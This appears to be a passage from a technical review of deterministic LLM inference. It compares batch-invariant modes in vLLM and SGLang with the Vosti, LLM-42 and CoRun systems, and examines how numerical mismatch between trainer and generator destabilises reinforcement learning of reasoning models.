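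The batch-invariant kernels gave the same output at all three batch sizes only with one or two GPUs. They left nearly eight outputs per problem, one for each of those two settings and up to three for each of the other two. Removing every effect of batch size would have left at most four, one for each number of GPUs. Batch size probably had no effect with two GPUs because they perform only one addition for each result, and a + b always rounds to the same value as b + a. With more GPUs, the partial results can be grouped in different ways, and the ordinary method of combining them can depend on the batch.

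Zhang and colleagues' tests avoided some features of a normal server. They turned off prefix reuse, but their version of vLLM did not let them turn off prompt chunking, which made the output vary even between identical runs when memory was short. They therefore ran Qwen3-32B one request at a time on two L40S GPUs, so that configuration did not really test different batch sizes.

On large batches in BF16, the tree-based matrix multiplication ran at 63% of the speed of cuBLAS, mainly because it stores and adds more intermediate sums. In FP32, the two were about equally fast. The effect on the whole model is smaller, because only the layers that divide their sums among GPUs need the tree. For Qwen3-8B on four Nvidia H20 GPUs with a batch of 64, the batch-invariant kernels added 10% to 33% to the running time, and the tree-based kernels added another 5% to 30%. Together they added 22% to 63%,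 depending on the lengths of the prompt and the answer.

### Where the guarantee ends

Even with tree-based kernels, outputs are guaranteed to repeat only for the same model on the same type of GPU, with the same number format and software. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes of hardware, kernel version and number format from their guarantee because these can alter the arithmetic.

A fixed tree cannot make different GPU models produce the same output, because it does not control the order in which the tensor cores add the numbers inside each part. Zhang and colleagues got a single output per problem on each of two GPU models, the L40S and the RTX PRO 6000, but did not report whether the outputs matched between the two. vLLM's *batch invariance* documentation page lists support for Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, but this doesn't mean a request gives the same bits on all three.

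A different number format changes the size of each rounding error, and a new software version may use a different tile size or instruction. New weights would generally change the logits even if the arithmetic were exact.

Changing the settings can have the same effect even when the hardware and software stay the same. Xin and colleagues tuned three versions of Detent for different levels of load. The two that did not split the attention sums gave identical text on all 1,319 GSM8K problems. The third split the sums, which changed the order of addition, so it could give different text. An operator therefore has to treat a retuned server as a new configuration.

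Fixing the order of addition also fails to make outputs repeatable if other requests affect the numbers being added. This can happen in FP8, where software commonly rescales numbers to fit the format's narrow range. If the software sets one scale for the whole batch, a large value in one request can change how the numbers in another are rounded. Xin and colleagues recommend either a separate scale for each token or a scale fixed in advance.

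## How complete and how costly are today's deterministic systems?

Thinking Machines published its batch-invariant kernels in September 2025. Qin and colleagues note that within a year, vLLM had a batch-invariant mode, SGLang had a deterministic mode, and DeepSeek had built batch-invariant kernels into the software that trains its V4 model. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek uses repeatable execution to debug that software, study training stability, and make the later stages of training reproducible.

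### What the production modes support

vLLM's mode is still in beta, and an operator turns it on with a single setting. vLLM's documentation lists Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation onward, AMD's Instinct GPUs and Intel GPUs. An earlier version of vLLM's page listed only Nvidia's H100 and newer data-centre chips, so support has widened. A separate vLLM plug-in covers some of Huawei's Ascend chips.

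The developers have tested the mode on models from Qwen3-0.6B up to DeepSeek-V3 and R1, including several mixture-of-experts models. They list Gemma 2 as tested, but not Gemma 3. The mode works across several GPUs because it adds their partial results in a fixed order, though it does not yet support layers of certain unusual sizes. For some models on recent Nvidia GPUs, it now adjusts the tile size of a matrix multiplication to suit the batch, which Thinking Machines' single configuration did not allow. The output stays deterministic only if every tile size adds the terms of each sum in the same order.

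SGLang's deterministic mode appeared less than two weeks after Thinking Machines' article. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the first version, which handled only dense models on one or two GPUs. Operators could choose FlashInfer, FlashAttention 3 or Triton as the attention backend (an interchangeable set of attention kernels), but only FlashAttention 3 allowed prefix reuse. According to SGLang's current manual page, *Deterministic Inference*, Triton now allows it too, but FlashInfer still does not. The page also gives a set-up for a mixture-of-experts model and lists additional backends for Ascend and Intel chips.

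SGLang had to change its scheduler as well as its kernels. In an example from LMSYS, two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together, and the server can process 8,192 tokens in one step. The ordinary scheduler takes the whole first prompt and fills the remaining space with 2,192 tokens of the second. The attention kernel works in blocks of 2,048 tokens, so this splits the second prompt's second block at a point that depends on the first prompt's length. In deterministic mode, the scheduler takes only 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the next block whole.

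### What they cost

The vLLM and SGLang manuals don't give speeds for deterministic mode. vLLM's includes only a warning that the mode may affect performance. When SGLang's deterministic mode launched, LMSYS measured how much longer it took to process 256 requests, using Qwen3-8B on one H200 GPU with prompts and answers of equal length.

| Attention backend | 1,024 tokens in and out | 4,096 tokens in and out | 8,192 tokens in and out |
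|---|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 43% | 46% | 24% |
| FlashAttention 3 | 27% | 30% | 36% |
| Triton | 55% | 45% | 45% |

The average slowdown for FlashInfer and FlashAttention 3 is 34%, which LMSYS presents as a significant improvement on the 61.5% in Thinking Machines' test. The comparison is rough because Thinking Machines used a different engine and replies of only about 100 tokens. LMSYS recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and set a target of reducing the slowdown to less than 20%.

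The available performance figures for vLLM's batch-invariant mode come from researchers promoting alternatives to it. Zhao and colleagues ran 300 requests from a production trace on Qwen3-235B with vLLM 0.25.0. The run took about 37 seconds in the default mode and about 124 seconds in the batch-invariant mode. Across their models and workloads, the batch-invariant mode cut throughput by up to 74%.

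### An audit of the logits

Most tests of these modes compare only texts. For their audit, Qin and colleagues compared every bit of the logits in vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19, running two models in BF16 on one H200. They tested four kinds of variation:

- For batching, they ran 32 prompts alone and in batches of two, four and eight, in different orders.
- For prompt chunks, they processed 18 prompts whole and in chunks of 64 to 1,024 tokens.
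- For prefill against decode, they used the forced replay described earlier, at 128 positions after each of three prompts.
- For prefix reuse, they compared a fresh calculation with one that took part of its cache from an earlier request.

As an earlier section described, the default modes failed many of these comparisons. The next table shows how many matched in the deterministic modes.

| Model | Mode and backend | Batch | Prompt chunks | Prefill against decode | Prefix reuse |
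|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, Triton | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, Triton | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
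| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

On Llama, vLLM passed every test with both backends, and SGLang passed every test with one of its two. On Gemma, all four combinations of engine and backend failed in every category, including batch invariance, the property vLLM's mode is named after.

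SGLang's Triton backend appeared fully deterministic at launch. LMSYS ran 50 trials with varying batches, and each prompt produced the same text every time. Those tests used Qwen3-8B, compared only texts and did not compare prefill with decode, so they could not have revealed the problem the audit found.

The percentages are weak evidence about ordinary traffic, because the prompts were random tokens with lengths chosen to fall near the boundaries where kernels change their behaviour. A mismatch in the last bit of one logit also counts the same as a large error. Qin and colleagues caution that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug, because a mode may not have been designed to cover that kind of variation. This is a good explanation for mismatches in the prefill test, since batch invariance alone does not guarantee that prefill and decode will agree. It is a weaker explanation for those in the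 batch test, though vLLM's developers do not list Gemma 3 among the models they have checked.

### Where the mismatches come from

Gemma 3 has sliding-window layers, in which a token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. A kernel has to mask out older tokens, but it can skip the masking if every request in the batch is shorter than the window. According to Qin and colleagues, FlashAttention 3 decides whether to skip it based on an upper limit on length for the whole batch. Suppose the window is 1,024 tokens. A 500-token request needs no masking by itself, but if a 3,000-token request joins the batch, the kernel may switch to the masked version for both. That version divides the work into different tiles, so the short request's sums round differently.

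In SGLang, a similar decision also depends on the size of the table that records where the cache is stored. The table can be wider during decode even when the stored tokens are the same.

SGLang's Triton backend uses different numerical methods for prefill and decode, so splitting the cache the same way every time during decode does not make their results match.

vLLM's Triton backend has a subtler fault. Attention kernels exponentiate scores, which can produce enormous numbers, so they first subtract the largest score so far. This maximum starts at minus infinity. In some groupings, the kernel processes a tile in which every token is masked and replaces the minus infinity with zero. The number subtracted cancels out later in exact arithmetic, but it changes how the intermediate results round.

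Qin and colleagues confirmed these explanations with controlled tests, though they account for only some of the mismatches.

Numerical differences between prefill and decode can affect ordinary requests. When memory runs short, a server may discard an unfinished request's KV cache and later rebuild it with prefill. If the rebuilt values differ from the originals, the rest of the answer may depend on how busy the server was.

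### A definition for the whole system

Batch-invariant kernels cannot guarantee repeatable output if the engine gives them different inputs. Qin and colleagues' definition from the first section therefore covers only the whole system's output and does not mention batches or caches.

Let W be the configuration, including the model's weights, and let T be one run of the server. For a request r, view(r, T) is the list of pairs (ℓ, y) that the server produces for it, where ℓ is the exact bits of the logits and y is the chosen token. The system is deterministic if, for any two runs T₁ and T₂ under W and any requests r₁ and r₂ admitted in them,

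prompt(r₁) = prompt(r₂) and sampler(r₁) = sampler(r₂)

implies

view(r₁, T₁) ≤ view(r₂, T₂) or view(r₂, T₂) ≤ view(r₁, T₁)

Here sampler(r) is the sampler's state when the request begins, and ≤ means that the second list starts with the first or equals it.

Either run may start while other requests are in progress and with any cache that earlier requests could have left. The llama.cpp server described earlier would not meet this definition, because it repeated its answers only when its cache was restored to the same state.

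### How Vosti's proof works

Vosti is an inference engine that Qin and colleagues built to meet the definition. It selects its kernels when it starts and never changes them in response to load. It reuses a cached page only after checking that the page's tokens and all the tokens before them match the new request exactly. The proof has one part for the engine and one for the kernels.

The engine proof, which a program called Verus checks, shows that at every output

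logits = Forward(W, history)

where history is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and Forward is the result of processing that text from an empty cache. To prove this, Qin and colleagues show that the cache always holds the right values. For the token at position p,

stored KV value at p = f(W, history, p)

where f is the value that a fresh calculation would give. The statement is true when the server starts, because nothing is stored yet. Each step writes only freshly computed values into space that no other request is using, so if the statement was true before the step, it is true afterwards. It follows by induction that it is always true, whichever requests have shared, evicted or rebuilt parts of the cache. Equal histories then give equal logits, and equal sampler states give equal next tokens.

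This argument depends on a kernel giving a request the same result in any batch, which the second part proves. An automatic analyser compares two uses of the same kernel, such as processing a row in a large batch and processing it alone. It pairs the operations that affect the row and checks that they occur in the same order on equal inputs. For attention, it must also prove that visiting a fully masked tile does not change any bit of the running totals. Vosti's attention kernel keeps the old totals in that case, which avoids the kind of error found in vLLM's Triton backend.

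The proof assumes that the compiler and GPU perform the operations as written, and that the kernel guarantees mean the same thing in both parts of the proof. The attention proof also needs certain values to be finite, which the engine does not check while running. The analyser, a program of about 17,000 lines, has not been proved correct. The engine proof needed about 65,000 lines for 14,000 lines of code, so extending it to new features may take considerable work.

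Vosti's results matched in all 5,488 test comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. The system runs on only one GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models, which rules out many of the largest open-weight models.

Qin and colleagues measured speed on an H200 NVL. At a batch size of four, Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but processed prompts more slowly than either vLLM or SGLang. They also simulated four agents working at once, each starting with a prompt of about 16,000 tokens and taking six turns of 768 output tokens. Vosti finished these sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but SGLang's deterministic modes and both engines' default modes were faster than Vosti.

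### Generating first and checking afterwards

LLM-42 generates tokens with ordinary fast kernels and corrects any that might differ on another run. Gond and colleagues adapted this method from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. LLM-42 uses the same model for drafting and checking.

1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it into a changing batch, which makes the first output token repeatable.
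2. It generates a number of further tokens with fast kernels, alongside whatever other requests are present, but does not yet show them to the user.
3. It runs the model over all these tokens in one pass of fixed size, adding dummy tokens if there are too few. The size never changes, so the kernels always add in the same order.
4. It compares the tokens from the two calculations, keeps those before the first disagreement, and takes the checking pass's token at that point. It discards the rest and continues from there.
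5. It replaces the KV cache from the fast calculation with the one from the checking pass.

The invented example below shows a disagreement.

| Calculation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast kernels | So | we | add | |
| Checking pass | So | I | add | 5 |

The server releases "So I". It cannot use the last two tokens from the checking pass because that pass computed them as continuations of "So we". If all three tokens had matched, it would have released them plus the fourth. Every check yields at least one new token, so the process cannot get stuck.

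Replacing the cache is necessary even when every token matches, because the fast kernels may have left slightly different values that could change a later token. It also prevents a mismatch in one stretch from affecting the next, which begins from a repeatable state. A long chain of reasoning therefore needs more checks than a short answer but does not become harder to repeat as it grows.

### The cost of one deterministic request

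Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 for servers where only some requests, such as safety audits or regression tests, need repeatable output. They measured the effect of adding one such request to ten ordinary ones, using Llama-3.1-8B on an H100.

| Requests on the server | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 10 ordinary requests | 845 |
| 11 ordinary requests | 931 |
| 10 ordinary and 1 deterministic, with SGLang's deterministic mode | 415 |
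| 10 ordinary and 1 deterministic, with LLM-42 | 911 |

SGLang applies its slower kernels to the whole batch, so a single deterministic request in a batch of 11 cut combined throughput by 56%, according to the paper. LLM-42 checks only the request that needs it and lost about 2%. When Gond and colleagues ran 4,096 requests at once, SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36%.

Larger checking windows make checking faster but cause more recomputation. Checking takes up to 0.75 milliseconds per token with small windows and 0.05 with a window of 512, because a GPU handles large blocks more efficiently. But after a disagreement, the server must discard every later token in the window. It had to recompute about 7% of tokens with a window of 32 and 46% with a window of 256. LLM-42 gets most of the speed of large windows and most of the reduction in recomputation from small ones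 by checking small windows from several requests in one pass, for example 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

The prototype briefly pauses all other requests during every check. It also cannot reuse cached prefixes, because prefill and decode add numbers in different orders, so it has to reprocess the earlier turns of a conversation at each new turn.

Results differ on how well LLM-42 performs when every request needs repeatable output. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. Zhao and colleagues, who were testing a competitor to their own system, found it slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The two results do not strictly contradict each other because the groups used different models and baselines.

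Larger models may also cause more disagreements. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 discarded 18% of the tokens it generated with Qwen3-8B, 24% with Qwen3-32B and 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They suggest that rounding differences sometimes change which experts process a token. This would fit the large expert effects Yu and colleagues measured.

### Keeping every batch the same size

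CoRun, Zhao and colleagues' system, prevents differences instead of correcting them. Most ordinary kernels give a request the same result at any position in a batch of fixed size, so CoRun always runs them at the same batch size.

It processes each prompt alone, so the calculation doesn't depend on other requests and short prompts don't have to be padded to the length of long ones. For decode, it sets a maximum number of requests, such as 256, and always runs a batch of that size, filling any empty places with dummy tokens.

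Decode attention and the addition of results from different GPUs can vary even at a fixed size, so CoRun turns off attention splitting during decode and adds the GPUs' results in a fixed tree. It also pads the sampler's input and ties random numbers to the request, as described earlier. CoRun starts a request only when it has enough memory for the longest possible answer, so the server never has to discard and rebuild the request's cache.

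Zhao and colleagues state the guarantee as

Y(x, s; C, p, a) = Y(x, s; C′, p′, a′)

where Y is the sequence of output tokens, x the prompt, s the seed, C the other requests, p the position in the batch and a the order of arrival. The proof is again by induction. Processing the prompt alone gives both runs the same starting state, and each fixed-size step preserves it. The argument relies on processing the same prompt in the same way each time, so it would not cover a server that takes part of the prompt from a cache. The batch size is also part of the configuration, and an operator who changes the maximum from 256 to 128 may get different answers.

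CoRun's guarantee was tested only on answers of at most eight tokens. For each of three models, 32 prompts produced the same tokens and log-probabilities when run alone as in a batch of 32. For reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens, support for the guarantee therefore comes mainly from the proof, which depends on the kernels behaving as it assumes.

CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode on Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Tencent's Hy3. The paper does not name the GPUs. The gain was smallest on a production trace with a few very long answers, because CoRun was still running a full-size batch near the end, when only one request was left. In a test with one active request, padding the batch to more than 64 places made CoRun slower than the batch-invariant mode. CoRun suits benchmark runs and other large jobs that keep the server full, while LLM-42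 suits services with varying load.

### Optimisation that breaks the guarantee

Companies and researchers increasingly use AI agents to write faster kernels. Optimizing for speed can remove batch invariance, and ordinary tests can miss this fault. Bao and colleagues found it in 19 of 83 published kernels.

They then gave three kernel-writing agents, all using Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, a set of demanding tasks. About 95% of the finished kernels passed the ordinary accuracy test, but only 68% of those were batch-invariant, with a low of 49% for one agent. The tasks concentrated on operations such as attention, where splitting the work according to batch size can gain speed, so the rate may be higher for kernels in general.

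To fix this, Bao and colleagues added two checks to the agents' usual process. The first reads the source code and rejects a kernel if something like the number of splits depends on the batch size. The second runs the same input in several batches and compares the outputs bit for bit. When a kernel fails, the agent gets an explanation and tries again. The share of accurate kernels with no confirmed violation rose to 92%, and the kernels kept 92% of their average speed advantage over the reference programs.

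In a separate test on 200 labelled kernels, the bitwise comparison alone detected 55% of the violations, reading the code detected 83%, and both together detected 92%. Running a kernel can miss a violation because the kernel may change its order of addition only at a batch size that nobody tried. An engine that passes a test suite can therefore still have hidden batch effects, and a faster kernel added later can introduce new ones. Vosti guards against this by refusing to run any kernel configuration outside its verified set.

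### Guarantees and costs

The overheads below cannot be used to rank the systems, because they come from different models, GPUs and workloads. Some also compare a system with default inference, while others compare it with another deterministic mode.

| System | What it guarantees or aims for | What it leaves out | Measured cost | Hardware and workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | Same output for any batch size or order of requests | Gemma 3 is not among the tested models and failed all four audit tests | 124 seconds, against 37 by default | Qwen3-235B, GPU not named; 300 requests from a production trace |
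| SGLang, deterministic mode | Same output for any batch and any prompt chunks, and prefix reuse with some backends | Prefill and decode disagree with Triton; FlashInfer has no prefix reuse | 24% to 55% more time than default | Qwen3-8B, one H200; 256 requests with 1,024 to 8,192 tokens in and out |
| Vosti | Same logits under all four kinds of variation, by proof | Several GPUs and mixture-of-experts models; the compiler and GPU are trusted | Slower than default modes; sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as with vLLM's batch-invariant modes | Llama and Gemma models, one H200 NVL; four simulated agents with long prompts |
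| LLM-42 | Same tokens for the requests that ask for it | Prefix reuse and ordinary speculative decoding | 911 tokens per second, against 931 by default | Llama-3.1-8B, H100; 11 requests, one of them deterministic |
| CoRun | Same tokens whatever the other requests, batch position or order of arrival | Prompts partly taken from a cache, and changes to the maximum batch size | 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but slower than it for a lone request with heavy padding | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3, GPU not named; 300 requests per workload |

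## What does numerical mismatch do when reasoning is trained by reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train reasoning models, the model writes several chains of reasoning for each problem, a checker scores the final answers, and a weight update makes the chains with higher-scoring answers more likely. A rounding difference can do more harm during this training than in ordinary use because it affects the weight update, and the updated model writes the next round of answers.

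### Two programs with the same weights

Most reinforcement learning systems use one program, such as vLLM, to generate answers and another to train on them. The trainer processes each finished answer in one pass, recomputes the probability of every token and adjusts the weights. The two programs use different kernels, so they round differently even when they load the same weights. The resulting difference in token probabilities is called the training-inference mismatch.

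In the simplest method, REINFORCE, each answer contributes this to the update:

A × Σ_t ∇ log p(y_t)

Here y_t is the token at step t, p is its probability in the trainer, and ∇ log p is the change in the weights that raises p fastest. A is the advantage, the answer's reward minus the average reward for answers to the same problem. If four of eight answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.5 and each wrong one −0.5.

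This formula is valid only for on-policy training, in which the answers come from the same probabilities that the trainer is adjusting. In practice they come from the generator's slightly different probabilities, q. The ratio for one token is

k_t = p(y_t) / q(y_t)

and the ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios. If every token ratio were 1.001, the product over 5,000 tokens would be 1.001^5000, or about 148.

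Real ratios fall on both sides of 1, so they partly cancel. If their logarithms varied independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001, the product over 5,000 tokens would typically be within about 7% of 1. But they don't cancel fully, because the generator more often picks tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the trainer does. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, measured this on 512 answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which averaged about 5,600 tokens. The mean of log q − log p was 0.00065 per token, or 3.7 per answer. The trainer therefore gave a typical answer about 1/39 of the probability that the generator did.

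That mean is an estimate of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The divergence is zero when they are identical.

### Training with identical bits

Thinking Machines tested the effect of the mismatch in three training runs on mathematics problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. With no correction, the reward collapsed partway through, and the loss and KL divergence jumped at about step 318. A second run used importance weighting, which multiplies each token's contribution to the update by p/q, the trainer's probability for the token divided by the generator's. If the generator gives a token a probability of 50% and the trainer gives it 60%, the token appears in about 50 of 100 samples, each with a weight of 1.2, so together they count as 60. The weighted run trained smoothly, with a KL divergence of around 0.001.

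For the third run, the researchers changed the trainer so that its probabilities matched those of their batch-invariant generator bit for bit. Training was again smooth, and the KL divergence stayed at exactly zero. Either exact agreement or importance weighting was therefore enough to prevent the collapse. The experiment can't show which is better, because it used only one model and one reported run of each kind.

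### An exact reference for comparison

Zhong, Ling and colleagues built a generator called VeXact to isolate the effect of numerical mismatch (*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, 2026). It uses the same model code as the trainer and batch-invariant kernels, so its token probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit.

They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with either vLLM or VeXact as the generator. The validation reward comes from AIME 2024.

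| Generator | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before it began to decline at step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

If the validation reward is the share of problems solved, the final gap is 14 of 30 problems, far more than the chance variation described earlier. A smaller dense model, Qwen3-1.7B, was also much more stable with VeXact.

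This comparison isolates the cause better than most earlier ones. Switching to a finer number format also changes the precision of the updates, and importance weighting changes the learning rule. Popular methods such as GRPO usually make several updates from each batch of answers, so the weights drift from the ones that generated them. These methods also clip large changes, which can hide the mismatch. Zhong and colleagues used REINFORCE with one update per batch and no clipping. If the trainer ran the same kernels in both cases, only the generator's arithmetic differed.

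### Why the choice of old probabilities does not solve it

GRPO divides a token's current probability by its old probability, the one it had when the model wrote the answer, and clips the ratio to limit each update. The trainer can recompute the old probability or take it directly from the generator. Zhong and colleagues tried both with Qwen3-1.7B.

With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped almost to zero after step 1,665. With the generator's own probabilities instead, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. VeXact also did better in runs with two other random seeds and a Llama model.

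When the trainer recomputes the token probabilities, both halves of the ratio come from the trainer, so the ratio starts at exactly 1 and clipping does not account for any mismatch with the generator. Using the generator's probabilities fixes that, but the update still adjusts the trainer's version of the model, and some of the changes do not carry over to the generator. In a short test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update with vLLM, falling for tokens in good answers or rising for tokens in bad ones, compared with none with VeXact.

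The mismatch can also be hard to detect. In the run with recomputation, two common divergence measures stayed close to their values in the VeXact run for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025; not the Qi group that wrote *BlockLock*) suggests that a growing mismatch could serve as an early warning of collapse. The findings are compatible, because the measures that missed the problem compared the trainer with its own earlier probabilities, and a useful warning has to compare the trainer with the generator.

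### How much weight to give each token

Importance weighting is correct on average, but the product of thousands of token ratios can be enormous for a few answers, which then dominate the update. Truncated importance sampling lowers any weight above a cap to the cap. Masking drops the token or answer instead. Both make updates steadier but introduce some bias.

Qi and colleagues compared these methods on 1,460 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B already solved 20% to 80% of the time. A model trained with a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. Where the table gives two figures, each comes from a different training program.

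| Method | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, GRPO without correction | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| BF16, truncated weight for each token | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| BF16, masked weight for each whole answer | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16 in both generator and trainer | 99% | Stable |

Zhong and colleagues got better results by combining truncated token weights with a rule that rejects any answer whose total mismatch is too large. Their training closely followed the VeXact run. However, they could check their settings against an exact reference, which most developers do not have.

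The cap is hard to choose because the same numerical error affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. Yu and colleagues show that

k = p + (1 − p) e^ε

where ε is the difference between the two programs in the token's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If e^ε is 2, a token with p = 0.1 has a ratio of 1.9, while one with p = 0.99 has a ratio of only 1.01. A fixed cap therefore mostly affects unlikely tokens. Their method, calibrated importance sampling, uses a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), which is looser for unlikely tokens and tighter for likely ones.

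They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy over three seeds.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token weights | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Truncated token weights | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
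| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

The gains are clearest for the first model. For the other two, they are about as large as the variation between seeds or only a few times larger. Yu and colleagues were also testing their own method. A badly chosen cap did far more harm than no correction. With a fixed cap of 1.13, the first model's average fell to 8.9%, well below its score before training.

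### Finer rounding

Qi and colleagues argue that BF16's coarse rounding is the root cause of the mismatch and that using FP16 instead virtually eliminates it. Measured over whole answers, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller with FP16. Training was also more stable with FP16 than with BF16 on a dense 14-billion-parameter model, on a mixture-of-experts model, and with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights.

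The benefit came from training, since the starting scores were similar. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32.

Very small updates can round to zero because of FP16's narrower range. Standard training software avoids this by multiplying the loss by a large factor and dividing it out later. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that very large models might still produce numbers too big for the format.

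Their results for mixture-of-experts models conflict with those of Yu and colleagues, who found FP16 at most 0.3 points better than no correction. Yu and colleagues trained on easier, school-level problems, and Qwen3-30B-A3B already solved 95% of GSM8K before training. The models they trained without correction still improved on average, so FP16 had no collapse to prevent. FP16 also makes the two programs less likely to use different experts, but doesn't guarantee that they use the same ones.

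### Rounding in the same places

Ke and colleagues kept BF16 and changed where the trainer rounds. Suppose a calculation produces 1.003 and then multiplies it by 3. If separate kernels do the two steps, the first stores 1.003 in BF16 as 1.0, and the result is 3.0. A fused kernel, which does both steps, can keep 1.003 in FP32, get 3.009 and round that to 3.0156 in BF16. Compiling a model for speed often fuses kernels.

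They tested all four combinations of compiled and uncompiled programs:

| Generator | Trainer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | Compiled | Stable |
| Uncompiled | Uncompiled | Stable |
| Compiled | Uncompiled | Collapsed |
| Uncompiled | Compiled | Collapsed |

With an uncompiled trainer, switching to an uncompiled generator restored stability, even though the uncompiled generator rounds more of its intermediate values to BF16. This is strong evidence that numerical agreement between trainer and generator matters more than precision.

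Ke and colleagues then looked for a smaller change than compiling the whole trainer. They found three parts of the Qwen models where compilation changes when values are rounded, including RoPE, the step that encodes each token's position. All four models they tested collapsed under ordinary BF16 training but stayed stable when the trainer kept RoPE's intermediate values in FP32, as the compiled generator does. This change added about 1% to 2% to the trainer's computing time.

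This fix reduced the KL divergence by just 22%, 3% and 9% in the three models measured before training, so the average size of the mismatch does not reliably predict the harm it does. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some parts of a model may affect the updates more than those elsewhere, but they did not establish why RoPE matters so much. The evidence is also limited to two sets of mathematics problems and one family of models.

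### Replaying the choice of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the trainer can select different experts than the generator did. Replay prevents this by recording which experts the generator chose for each token and making the trainer use the same ones. Ke and colleagues cite earlier work in which replay stabilised training, but neither they nor Yu and colleagues tested replay.

Replay would probably not remove all of the mismatch. Yu and colleagues found that large errors became more common as the two programs disagreed in more layers, but switched experts did not seem to explain all of the errors. VeXact does not need replay, because the router gets identical inputs in both programs.

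### Precision, kernels or stale weights?

Large training systems often let the generator keep working with old weights while the trainer updates its own copy. The two programs then disagree for a reason that has nothing to do with rounding. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two effects by running the trainer once more with the generator's old weights:

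log(p_new / q) = log(p_new / p_old) + log(p_old / q)

The first term on the right is the effect of stale weights, and the second is the effect of numerical mismatch. Suppose the generator gives a token a probability of 0.50, and the trainer gives it 0.51 with the old weights and 0.60 with the updated ones. Stale weights account for 0.163 of the total difference of 0.182 in log probability, and numerical mismatch accounts for 0.020.

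Li and colleagues trained small models on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. They used either an FP8 generator with current weights to create a large numerical difference, or a BF16 generator that kept its initial weights. The numerical difference stayed at about 0.02 per token, while the effect of stale weights grew about a hundredfold over 40 steps.

The best correction depended on the source of the mismatch. One option, score centering, uses the fact that the correct update would be zero if every possible next token had the same advantage. Sampling from the wrong probabilities makes this update nonzero, and score centering subtracts the excess. The table gives Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy after 40 steps. For comparison, accuracy was 8.2% before training and 46.5% when the generator was in BF16 and had current weights.

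| Correction | FP8 generator, current weights | BF16 generator, old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated token weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the numerical difference stays roughly constant, while stale weights create a feedback loop in which each biased update makes the next one worse. Their method copies the trainer's weights to the generator when the ratios p_new/p_old vary so much that a batch weighted by them is only as informative as an unweighted batch less than half its size. Qwen3-1.7B reached 51.9% with this method, compared with 57.6% when the generator used current weights.

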